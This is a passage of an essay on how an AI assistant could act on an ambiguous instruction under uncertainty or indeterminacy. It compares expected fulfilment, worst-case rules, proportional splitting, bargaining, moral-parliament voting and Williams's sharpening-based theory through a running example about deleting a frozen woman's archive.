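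Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Both methods used the same software to predict goals. With the all-goals method, participants finished faster and moved the joysticks less, but they felt less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for the one-goal method to 7 for the all-goals method. This preference for the one-goal method was not statistically significant in such a small group. Some of those who preferred it had often steered against the robot when it assisted with every goal.

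In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) added a harder task. They asked 23 able-bodied people to position a fork held by a robot arm above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, the one-goal method, the all-goals method and full automation.

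The one-goal method helped for only 31 per cent of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the level of confidence it needed to begin. With the all-goals method, people needed an average of 18.5 seconds to position the fork. They also succeeded more often, used the joystick less and switched modes less than with the one-goal method. The one-goal method was not significantly faster than having no help. This time people ranked the all-goals method above the one-goal method, but they again felt less in control. Full automation was the fastest, but the robot chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

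The all-goals method did so well because of how the task was arranged. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start and was the same for every bite, so the robot could do it without knowing which bite the person wanted. But when a robot hand is directly between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, and the all-goals method gives no help until one goal becomes more likely.

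The comparison also doesn't quite test the best-reading rule, because the one-goal robot waited for confidence, like an assistant that won't act on a reading until its weight passes a threshold. A robot that acted on its best guess from the first second would also have turned the fork downwards, whichever bite it guessed. So the feeding study is good evidence against waiting to be sure when some help is useful on every reading. It is weaker evidence about what to do when the readings call for different actions from the start, as in Ana's case.

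A third experiment had mixed results. Another 28 people wrapped gifts with a robot called HERB. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes while HERB stamped the tops, and HERB had to avoid whichever box the person was working on. Javdani and colleagues compared the all-goals method with a one-goal method and with stamping the boxes in a fixed order:

| Method | Average time for the whole task | Trials with a collision |
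|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 58.6 seconds | 12 of 26 |
| One goal | 60.6 seconds | 8 of 26 |
| All goals | 65.9 seconds | 0 of 26 |

The study counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. The all-goals method had no collisions, and people spent less time waiting for the robot than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62). But it was the slowest method overall, and once the analysis allowed for collisions, people did not rate any method above the others. Its safety may have had little to do with weighing goals, because the all-goals robot kept tracking the person and changing its plan, while the one-goal robot stopped tracking once it had chosen a box. A one-goal robot that kept updating its prediction might have avoided many of the same collisions.

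### When there is nothing more to learn

The robots in these studies used an optimistic shortcut called hindsight optimization, which meant calculating as if they would learn the person's goal at the next moment. This does little harm when somebody is holding a joystick, since every movement reveals more about the goal, but Ana will reveal nothing more unless medicine revives her.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that weighing every reading can amount to being certain of a single averaged goal. In its example, a designer scores different kinds of terrain for a robot. She wants it to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass, but she forgets about lava because there was none where she tested the robot. The robot should treat her scores as evidence of what she wanted, and since any score for lava would have fitted her tests equally well,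 it should be unsure how bad lava is. But if it then maximizes its expected reward, it will behave exactly as if lava certainly had its average score. If that average is harmless, the robot will drive into the lava.

The same is true of the archive. An assistant certain that the weighted sums in the original table were Ana's own scores would still encrypt, just as one torn between two readings would. The averaged goal can therefore favour a hedge, but being unsure does not make the assistant any more careful than the average scores require.

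Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted more caution than this, so they had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst of several plausible sets of scores. In simple simulated landscapes, this robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the designer's scores literally. It would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

The choice made under a worst-case rule also depends on where each scale has its zero. With the original scores, encrypting the archive has the best worst case, at 7. Suppose we instead score each option relative to leaving the archive alone. Encrypting then scores +7 on reading A and −2 on reading B, deleting scores +10 and −10, and leaving the archive alone scores 0 on both. Leaving it alone now has the best worst case, although nothing about Ana has changed. Encrypting still has the highest expected fulfilment, by the same margin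 as before.

The reduction to an averaged goal no longer holds if the assistant might learn something later. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, analyses an agent that does not know its goal until somebody reveals it at some future step *t*. He proves that the value of the agent's behaviour up to that point has two parts:

(1 − γ) E[Σ γ^i R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)]

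In the first part, R̄ is the average reward over the possible goals, added up over the situations s_i that the agent passes through from step 0 to step *t*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the expected value. In the second part, POWER measures how well the agent could serve the possible goals, on average, from the situation it is in when it learns which one is correct. Similarly, a restaurant with no customers yet should prepare ingredients that suit many different orders. As the expected wait to learn the goal grows without limit, the second part disappears, and the best the agent can do is maximize the average reward.

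The second part can justify waiting. Suppose Ana's diary has a probability q of turning up within a year and settling what she meant, and that a year's delay lowers the score on reading A by one point. If the diary turns up, the assistant can delete the archive for a score of 9 if she meant A, or leave it alone for 10 if she meant B, for an expected score of 9.4. If it doesn't, the assistant can encrypt the archive a year late, for an expected score of 6.8. Waiting therefore has an expected score of 6.8 + 2.6q, compared with 7.4 for encrypting now, so waiting is better if q is above about 23 per cent.

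## The case for giving each reading a share of influence

Under expected fulfilment, a reading gains influence when its scores get larger, even if it is no more probable than before. Some philosophers think a reading's influence should depend only on its weight. A reading with a weight of 0.4 would then get 40 per cent of the influence, whether as a share of the money, a position in an imagined negotiation or a number of votes.

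### Dividing resources in proportion

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the name Proportionality for the view that someone with x per cent confidence in a moral theory should use x per cent of her resources as that theory recommends. For Jane, whose case they call Torn Up, this means giving 60 per cent of her fortune to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens. They say this answer is attractive because neither charity helps or hinders the other, and because the donation is high-stakes under both theories compared with the other decisions Jane expects to face. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to divide their giving in a similar way.

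The same question arises if Ana also asked for £10,000 to go to "the animal shelter" and her town has two. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure she meant the first, proportional division sends £6,000 to the first and £4,000 to the second. On average, £5,200 reaches the right shelter (0.6 × £6,000 + 0.4 × £4,000). Sending everything to the first would raise the average to £6,000, but with a 40 per cent chance that the right shelter gets nothing. As with Jane's donation, splitting can also maximise expected fulfilment if each extra pound does less good than the last. The best split by that measure is exactly 60:40 if the score on each reading rises with the logarithm of the sum the intended shelter receives.

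People may also split things out of habit. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes investors who often put four fifths of their savings into bonds when offered four bond funds and one share fund, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four share funds often put only a fifth into bonds. Lloyd accepts that this looks irrational, but reports that the intuition in favour of splitting donations between moral theories survives reflection much better. That defence doesn't help much with the shelters, because which one Ana meant is a question of fact, and Lloyd agrees that proportional splitting looks like a bias when the doubt is about facts.

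Proportionality also gives no guidance on choices that cannot be divided. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' example, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man, George, in front of it. You have 10 per cent confidence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. You cannot divide the push to match those percentages, and a partial measure such as dangling his legs over the track would still violate his rights. Ana's archive can be divided, but deleting half of it scores only 3 on each reading.

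### Bargaining between representatives

Kaczmarek and colleagues try to fix this with a model they call Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory has an imagined representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's confidence in the theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts that leave both parties better off. Jane's representatives have nothing to trade, so she splits her money 60:40. If their favourite charities would cancel out each other's work, the representatives could agree to fund a third.

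When the options cannot be divided, each representative holds a lottery ticket instead of money. The ticket's chance of winning equals the person's confidence in that representative's theory, and the winner decides what the person does. Before the draw, the representatives can agree on what they will do if they win.

In Ana's case, A's representative would delete the archive after winning, and B's would leave it alone. A's representative expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and B's expects 0.4 × 10 = 4. If both promise to encrypt the archive whoever wins, A's representative gets 7 and B's gets 8. Both gain, so they agree, and the assistant encrypts the archive without having to compare points on A's scale with points on B's.

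The representatives can't make such a deal in George's case, because whatever pleases one displeases the other. The model then gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of its inventors finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the person then does whatever the lottery would have been most likely to select, which in this case means not pushing George.

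The second version has its own problem when there are only two options. In the earlier example of the holiday photographs, A's representative has no reason to concede, so the assistant deletes them, even though wrongly deleting them would be a far worse mistake than wrongly keeping them. Bargaining leads to the encrypted archive when encryption is available, but without a third option it can be as risky as the best-reading rule.

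Kaczmarek and colleagues see it as a strength that a representative who is indifferent between two options may refuse to help the others. This lets someone who is mostly confident in ordinary morality keep some money for a new car, despite some sympathy for a theory that requires giving almost all of it to charity. The same freedom is less desirable in an assistant because, like the simple best-reading rule, it could let the assistant delete the archive today even when waiting would lose nothing under reading A.

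### The weighted Nash solution

Sometimes several contracts would benefit both representatives, and the model needs a way to choose between them. The usual method comes from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies the representatives' gains over what they would get without a deal and selects the option with the largest product. A deal that gives each of them 4 extra points (4 × 4 = 16) therefore beats one that gives them 2 and 6 (2 × 6 = 12). Nash proved in 1950 that no other method satisfies four conditions:

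- Rescaling one bargainer's scores doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have been selected makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version, which raises each gain to the power of the person's confidence in the theory. For Ana's archive, the quantity to maximize is:

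(score on A − 6)^0.6 × (score on B − 4)^0.4

The disagreement point is what the representatives expect from the lottery if they fail to agree, here 6 and 4. Encrypting gives them gains of 1 and 4 over that point, for a weighted product of about 1.74. B's representative would refuse deleting because it would leave them 4 points worse off than no deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow deals that involve chance. If the assistant encrypts with probability p and otherwise deletes, the gains are 4 − 3p and 8p − 4. Their product is largest, at about 1.89, when p is 5/6, so the solution is to encrypt with probability 5/6 and delete with probability 1/6.

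Multiplying B's scores by 10 doesn't change this. B's representative then expects 40 points without a deal, and every gain on B is ten times as large, but the product still peaks at 5/6. Splitting reading A into two versions with weights of 0.3 each also makes no difference, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the powers because the weights already affect what each representative expects without a deal. If they allowed the same lotteries, their product would peak at a probability of 11/12 for encrypting, which would fall to 7/9 if A had two representatives. Without the powers, the result again depends on how the readings are counted.

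The lottery carries a one-in-six chance of losing everything, which Ana might not accept. It scores 7.5 on reading A and about 6.7 on reading B, while encrypting scores 7 and 8. Its expected fulfilment is about 7.2, compared with 7.4 for encrypting. The lottery would be better for her only if a point on A were worth more than about 1.8 points on B, and bargaining was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary. The risk of deletion arises because A's representative can threaten to walk away and take a 60 per cent chance of getting its way completely. Such threats make sense between two people with opposing interests, but Ana has no reason to threaten herself. The version that takes whichever action is most probable would encrypt instead.

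### What happens without a deal

The solution also depends heavily on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. They suggest several possibilities, which lead to different decisions about the archive:

| What happens without a deal | Scores on A and B | Weighted Nash solution |
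|---|---|---|
| A lottery lets each reading decide with its own weight | 6 and 4 | Encrypt with probability 5/6, delete with probability 1/6 |
| Each representative gets the worst available score | 0 and 0 | Encrypt |
| The assistant does nothing | 0 and 10 | Leave the archive alone |

If the assistant does nothing without a deal, B's representative already has the best result and will reject any change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would pick whichever disagreement point (the outcome if there is no deal) gives satisfactory answers overall. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the idea of a fair share of property better justifies theirs. The assistant can't learn from either approach what Ana would have wanted to happen by default. This would be less of a problem if Ana and her sister had owned the archive jointly and meant different things by the instruction, because there might then be a real default,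 such as what a court would do if they could not agree.

### Which decisions to bargain over together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection to bargaining concerns Jenny, who faces two separate choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal confidence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one, which score the combinations as follows:

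| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the representatives bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and the solution is to toss a fair coin each time. Jenny then has a one-in-four chance of an outcome that scores −9 on both theories. If they bargain over both choices at once, each gives way on the choice that matters less to its theory. Jenny then lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

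The same could happen with Ana's instructions if she had also said that her sister should have her piano when she died. The two readings of "die" would then disagree about the piano as well as the archive. The assistant would have to decide whether to treat these as one negotiation or two, and nothing Ana said would help it decide. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines deals in which one theory's representative gives way over tonight's dinner in return for more charity work later. But such a deal needs a later decision in which to return the favour, and Ana's assistant may not have one.

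Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the representatives should bargain over whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices at once, so she should consider them together. The negotiation stays manageable because nobody can plan every decision for the rest of their life. This works less well for an assistant, because software might consider thousands of future decisions at once. The limit on the negotiation would then depend on the assistant's computing power, which has nothing to do with what Ana wanted.

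Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the Nash solution captures what attracts people to splitting. If every pound counts equally, then under the solution, dividing Ana's £10,000 between the shelters 60:40 is as good as tossing a weighted coin to decide which shelter gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin, though Lloyd is less sure that the result is implausible.

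In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, in which the theories' scores are first rescaled to have the same spread. But in the published version of 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they judged bargaining "not obviously superior" to MEC but not clearly inferior either, partly because it is somewhat better at preventing theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision.

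Plant also argues that representatives who are certain of their own theories seem to have no use for evidence. A philanthropist with 40 per cent confidence in one theory might expect more study to bring her to 50 per cent. The representative of the other theory would then oppose the study, because that representative would expect to lose influence. The example is odd, since someone who expects to reach 50 per cent on average should already be at 50 per cent. The problem may also be milder for readings of a person's wishes. In the earlier example of Ana's diary, each representative is sure of being right and so expects the diary to raise their own weight from 0.5 to 0.52 on average. Both would agree to open it, though they would do so to gain influence rather than to find out what Ana meant.

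### Voting

Another way to share influence is to hold a vote. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), the delegates negotiate and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The second version of Moral Marketplace Theory uses much the same device.

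In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40 per cent confident that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and divides the rest of her confidence among three views on which eating it is wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, she would eat the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it. But this is a guess about how imaginary delegates would behave, and different rules of debate could change the result. They acknowledge that specifying the parliament fully might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

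Computer experiments require more exact rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents by trial and error on small grids where a trolley was about to hit one to ten people. The agents used two moral theories, a utilitarian one that counted everyone harmed and a deontological one that counted only harm the agent caused. They followed a principle that Ecoffet and Lehman called Proportional Say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the scale of its scores.

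Nash voting and variance voting are two ways of applying the principle. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program, with a budget of votes to spend for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. In variance voting, the agent rescales each theory's scores to a standard spread, weights them by credence and adds them up, so the theories cannot vote tactically.

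When the agent made a single choice about whether to divert the trolley towards one bystander, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the main track. This was because the program voting for each theory had learned to spend its whole budget on the action that theory favoured, even when the theory favoured it only slightly. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the programs sometimes saved votes for later, and the stakes began to affect the decision. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the decision even with a single trolley.

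Another test let the agent do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley or, as an added compromise, divert it towards two people. Diverting was nearly as good as pushing on the utilitarian theory and much less bad on the deontological one. Apart from a few artefacts, Nash voting never chose the compromise, while variance voting chose it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. In Ana's case, Nash voting would likewise delete the archive, because A's program could outvote B's.

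Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a large number of people. Neither theory recommended pressing it, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. This happened because the button took up more of the utilitarian theory's range of scores, which weakened that theory's vote on everything else. Nash voting was unaffected. Ecoffet and Lehman relate this trade-off to a theorem by economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that any voting rule without chance or a dictator must sometimes choose an option that every voter likes less than another option, or let an irrelevant option change the result.

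Their argument against using chance also applies to Ana's lottery. If an agent had 0.1 per cent credence in a theory under which it should shut down the internet for ever, and it drew lots among its theories at every step, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within a thousand steps. An assistant that drew lots over every ambiguous instruction would likewise make some disastrous choices eventually.

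Ecoffet and Lehman also found that the result can depend on how the weights enter the vote. Suppose each theory's budget is proportional to its credence, and its number of votes is the square root of its budget. A theory with a credence of 0.6 then has 0.77 votes and beats one with a credence of 0.4, which has 0.63. But if the second theory splits into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, together they have 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore gave every theory the same budget and multiplied its votes by its credence afterwards.

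These experiments are small and now fairly old. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, some of the training was unstable, and they represented each moral theory with a few numbers. The experiments are useful mainly for exposing faults in the voting rules, and several of these faults can be checked by hand.

Among later papers, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) addresses theories with extreme stakes, and *Accounting for Context* (2026) adjusts the credences themselves to the situation. Its cautious rule caps a theory's credence, before rescaling, at the lowest credence of any relevant feature of the context, so a strong feature cannot make up for a weak one. The credences are then rescaled to sum to 1, so reducing one theory's share can increase another's even when the context gives that other theory no new support.

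## The case for settling the matter arbitrarily when meaning has run out

Expected fulfilment, bargaining and voting all weight each reading by the probability that it is correct. If Ana's meaning was indeterminate, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may not measure anything.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) gives the example of a doubtful promise. You remember exactly what you told Mary at a party about voting for her, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. Someone who had forgotten the conversation could look for witnesses and hope to learn that there was no promise. You already know everything that happened, so looking and hoping seem pointless. On some theories of vagueness, "you promised" is neither true nor false, and Williams thinks anyone who accepts this should have no confidence in the claim or in its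 denial. On this view, both of Ana's readings would have a weight of 0, so every action would have an expected fulfilment of 0.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that the facts ever run out like this. His view, epistemicism, is that vague words have exact boundaries, but nobody can know where they are because the boundaries shift with tiny changes in how a whole community talks. The word "die" would then either cover Ana's present state or not, and the 0.6 could be the assistant's confidence that it does. Williams agrees that doubt about borderline cases would then be ordinary doubt. His main objection concerns moral words such as "permissible", which seem to keep the same boundaries even when two communities use them differently. That objection doesn't obviously apply to "die", so an epistemicist can keep the weights in Ana's case, but must also believe that people who had never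 heard of cryonics used "die" in a way that fixed exactly which cryonics cases it covers.

Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron offer another way to keep using probabilities. They hold that the future can be open, so it can be indeterminate today whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that people should still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. If Ana meant "dead beyond any revival that will ever happen", the assistant could act on the probability that someone will revive her. This doesn't help if what she meant leaves the matter unsettled.

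### Alpha's choice

Williams works out what Alpha should do without using probabilities in the case of the Cabinet, a machine that Alpha enters and Omega leaves. A broker offers Alpha, who is selfish, the chance to make Omega rich for a small payment. Alpha's life so far counts for −100, further years add 100, riches add 100, and a party he can afford only by refusing the offer adds 10. Investing therefore scores +100 if he is Omega and −100 if he is not, while refusing scores +10 if he is Omega and −90 if he is not.

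Williams asks how Alpha might behave if he faced the offer many times, with his memory wiped in between and with different prizes for Omega. He describes four patterns:

- **Universal acceptance:** Alpha always invests, whatever the prize.
- **Universal rejection:** Alpha always refuses, whatever the prize.
- **Threshold:** Alpha invests whenever the prize is large enough.
- **Inconstant:** Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes refuses, even when the prize is the same.

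A weighted sum produces the threshold pattern. At even odds, for example, Alpha would invest whenever the riches were worth more than 20.

Williams favours the inconstant pattern and argues for it by elimination, using two assumptions spelled out in a 2013 draft. The first is that identity is what matters in survival, so a selfish person should care about Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. If Alpha always ignored Omega's welfare when their identity was indeterminate, it would follow that he was not Omega, and borderline survival would just be death. If he always took it into account, it would follow that he was Omega. The second assumption is that standard logic holds even in indeterminate cases, with every claim either true or false. This excludes the threshold pattern, which Williams thinks makes sense only if truth comes in degrees.

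The published paper offers this argument as a sketch of why the inconstant pattern is worth exploring, but the sketch has a gap. An Alpha who always avoided the worst possible outcome would refuse every offer, because −90 is better than −100. He could do this out of caution, without regarding Omega as a stranger. Similarly, an assistant that always kept archives in borderline cases could be guarding against irreversible loss, without assuming that reading B was correct.

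### Picking a sharpening and sticking to it

Williams's theory uses sharpenings. A sharpening makes a vague claim definitely true or false in a way that fits the settled facts. For instance, no sharpening can count one borderline patch as red and a redder one as not red. Alpha either survives or doesn't on each sharpening, so he can work out the best action for each one as if he were certain whether he survives.

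Williams combines two rules. Caprice, which he takes from Brian Weatherson, permits an action if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Investing is best on the sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega and refusing is best on the others, so Caprice permits both. Because Caprice would also permit favouring the same sharpening every time, Randomize adds that the choice must be random, with the chance of each action equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. If "die" covers Ana's state on 60 per cent of sharpenings, her assistant has a 60 per cent chance of deleting the archive and otherwise leaves it alone.

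But making a fresh random choice at every step can do harm. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's riches. Accepting leaves him with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he is not. On the sharpenings on which he doesn't survive, accepting is best, because −95 beats the −100 he would get by declining. But he would have done better on every sharpening by refusing to invest at the start, which would have left him with +10 or −90. If he chose afresh each time at even odds, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

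To prevent this, Williams requires that after each action Alpha rule out the sharpenings on which that action was wrong and choose only among the rest. Once Alpha has invested, he can no longer accept the buyback. In the same way, if Ana's assistant acted on reading A by deleting her archive, it would also have to hand over the piano that Ana wanted her sister to have when Ana died.

Williams tests the scoreboard on people's judgments of colour. With 99 borderline patches running from nearly red to nearly orange, there are 100 equally good places to put the boundary. A person who sees only the 91st patch has a 9 per cent chance of calling it red. If she goes through the patches in order and has called the first 90 red, only ten boundaries remain, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. This fits the pressure people feel to call the next patch red after calling its neighbour red. But people who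 finally switch to "not red" often go back and relabel the last few patches, which the scoreboard doesn't allow.

### Why there is no compromise

The theory forbids any action that is best on no sharpening, even if it does well on all of them. Williams gives an example close to Ana's case. A patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give excellent but expensive treatment, mediocre but cheap treatment, or none. If the doctor didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible way to limit the possible waste. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpenings on which the patient is alive, and giving no treatment is best on the others. The doctor has to pick one of these two options arbitrarily, because action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise".

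By the same reasoning, Ana's assistant may not encrypt the archive, because deleting it scores higher on reading A (10 to 7) and leaving it alone scores higher on reading B (10 to 8).

The obvious objection comes from the trapped miners case, which differs from Williams's example in what the person acting knows. The rescuer should block neither shaft, despite knowing that this is not the best action. But the rescuer doesn't know where the miners are, and that fact would settle the matter. The doctor in Williams's example may know everything about the patient's body. On each sharpening, the doctor is then like someone with full information, who has no reason to settle for second best.

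This explains the difference but doesn't quite justify the result. An assistant that follows Randomize can expect an average score of 6 on reading A and 4 on reading B, while encrypting would score 7 and 8. The assistant would be giving up an action that does better on both readings. The stakes also don't affect the odds. Suppose the archive held only the holiday photographs, and losing them would be terrible on reading B but hardly matter on reading A. The assistant would still delete them 60 per cent of the time.

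Whether compromise is banned also depends on what is indeterminate. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams considers someone with a box of goods to give to either an arts charity or a homelessness charity. The relative weight of the two causes is indeterminate within some range, such as between 0.4 and 0.6 for the arts. Suppose we knew that Ana wanted to protect both her privacy and her records, and only their relative weight was indeterminate within that range. If the scores on A measure privacy and those on B measure records, encrypting the archive scores between 7.4 and 7.6 overall, while deleting it or leaving it alone never scores more than 6. Encrypting is then best on every sharpening, so the same theory requires it.

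### Elga's puzzle

The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with combining random choice and a series of decisions. Suppose Alpha can invest now, refuse now, or accept a few extra dollars to decide in five minutes. Delaying looks like free money, since both options will still be open. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random later. If he expects an even chance of either choice and the extra dollars are worth 1, his options look like this:

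| Option | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | +10 | −90 |
| Delay, then choose at random | +56 | −94 |

Delaying is not best on either kind of sharpening, so Caprice forbids it. But the best complete plan always starts with delaying, followed by either investing for +101 or refusing for −89. So the rule for single decisions forbids the first step of every plan the theory recommends.

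Williams agrees that Alpha should delay, and defends two ways of reaching that conclusion. One is to find, for each sharpening, the best plan covering every situation that might arise. An action is permissible if it belongs to at least one of the plans not yet ruled out. Alpha can delay because all the plans begin with delay, and he needn't decide yet which one he is following. The drawback is that people normally explain a decision by what they want, what they believe and what they can do now, and few have a plan for everything.

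The more ambitious answer is that acting under indeterminacy involves making up one's mind. By investing, Alpha comes to believe that he is Omega, although nothing supports that belief over its opposite. Before he decides, he assumes that he will act rationally later. On sharpenings where he is Omega, investing is rational, so he expects to invest and delaying is worth +101. On the others, he expects to refuse and delaying is worth −89. Delaying is now the best option on both kinds of sharpening. But on each sharpening, Alpha is certain that he will make a choice that he knows has only a 50 per cent chance of happening. Williams finds this approach attractive but admits it is controversial, and keeps the complete plans as an alternative.

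Alpha may not toss a coin under either answer. If the broker offers the same extra dollars for letting a coin decide, the scores are again +56 and −94, and no later choice can improve them. So Williams distinguishes choosing randomly, which he allows, from choosing to randomize, which he forbids here. A person who takes one of two equally good cupcakes chooses randomly, without treating a coin toss as a third option. The distinction matters when the broker returns. If Alpha tossed a coin and ended up investing, he never took a side on whether he would survive, so nothing on the scoreboard rules out the bad buyback.

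Sarah Moss, another philosopher, objects to letting earlier choices bind later ones. She holds that whether an act is rational depends only on the person's state of mind at the time. In her view, someone whose beliefs leave several precise opinions open acts on the one they identify with, much as a person in a moral dilemma takes one side, and they may later switch to another. Alpha could then rationally accept the buyback, provided he had really changed his mind.

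This is easier to accept for Alpha, who bears the consequences of his own change of mind, than for Ana's assistant. If the assistant gave away the piano based on reading A and then kept the archive based on reading B, it would have failed to do what she asked on either reading. But Moss's view suits an assistant with no record of its earlier choices, since it couldn't take them into account anyway.

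### Survival and meaning by degrees

The weighted sum applies again if survival comes in degrees. *What Matters in Survival* summarizes Derek Parfit's 1984 defense of the claims that personal identity may be indeterminate and that it is not what matters in survival. Parfit thought we should care instead about psychological continuity and connectedness, which normally accompany identity. If Omega keeps only some of Alpha's memories and plans, Alpha might have reason to care about Omega to some extent.

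David Lewis thought that identity could matter as well. *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams 2014) examines Lewis's argument that caring about identity and caring about connectedness can amount to the same thing, because identity can be indeterminate. If "Alpha is Omega" is true to degree 0.5, Alpha can multiply his scores by 0.5. Investing then scores 0 and refusing scores −40, as in the version of the machine that gives him a 50 per cent chance of survival.

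*Indeterminate Oughts* illustrates such a sum with a bower bird that values only blue things. The bird can peck right to make one blue object, or left to make two borderline ones. Pecking left is better if each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, because it adds 1.2 rather than 1, but worse if the degree is 0.4, because it adds only 0.8. Similarly, if Ana is dead to degree 0.6, encrypting her archive again comes first, with a total of 7.4. The 0.6 now measures how far the word "die" applies to her instead of the assistant's doubt, as before.

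But someone who accepts degrees of truth doesn't have to add up scores this way. Williams also describes a rule that picks the action permissible to the highest degree. If only the best action is permissible, deleting the archive is permissible to degree 0.6, leaving it alone to degree 0.4, and encrypting it to degree 0. The rule therefore favours deletion, as My Favourite Option does. Williams notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty gives the wrong answer in cases like Miners. Degrees of truth thus support encryption only if we also assume that an action's value rises in proportion to them. Williams considers the degree view a leading option but doesn't say whether it or making up one's mind is correct.

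### Choosing for somebody else

Williams doesn't discuss AI assistants, but some of his examples involve choices that harm other people. In one, Alpha will receive some benefits before entering the Cabinet, and he has to choose whether Omega or another person, Beta, will do forced labour in return. Omega's labour would be twice as hard and last twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, Omega should do the work, because he will have had the benefits. If not, Beta should do it, because either of them would be working for someone else's gain and Beta would suffer less. Williams thinks that tossing a coin to decide would seem callous.

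Anyone who makes such a choice has a limited defence. A neutral observer can't call it wrong without taking a side on whether Alpha is Omega. But Alpha has to admit that the method is unreliable, because someone in the same position could have used it to reach the opposite decision. If the assistant deleted Ana's archive, it could tell her sister that no neutral observer could call the deletion wrong. Her sister could reasonably reply that the assistant might just as easily have kept the archive, and that encrypting it would have spared her the risk.

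Making up one's mind is also harder to defend when one is deciding for someone else. When Alpha decides that he is Omega, he settles a question about his own future. Ana's assistant would be forming a belief about her instruction that came neither from her nor from any evidence about her. Its choice might have some authority if she had appointed it to settle such questions, but she only asked it to delete an archive.

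A company that programs its assistants to decide borderline cases by lot faces a further problem, because it would be choosing to randomize, like someone who tosses a coin. With Ana's scores, always deleting would do better than the lottery on reading A, and always leaving the archive alone would do better on reading B. Williams's theory would therefore imply that the company should pick one reading arbitrarily and apply it to everybody, so a single groundless choice could decide what happened to thousands of archives.

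In practice, an assistant will rarely know that there is no fact about what someone meant. Ana may have had a definite meaning that the assistant can't discover. Williams shows how the theory can include this kind of doubt, using an example in which Alpha is only 50 per cent sure that he will enter the Cabinet. Alpha's confidence that he will be around tomorrow evening is 1 on the sharpenings on which the Cabinet preserves him, and 0.5 on the others.

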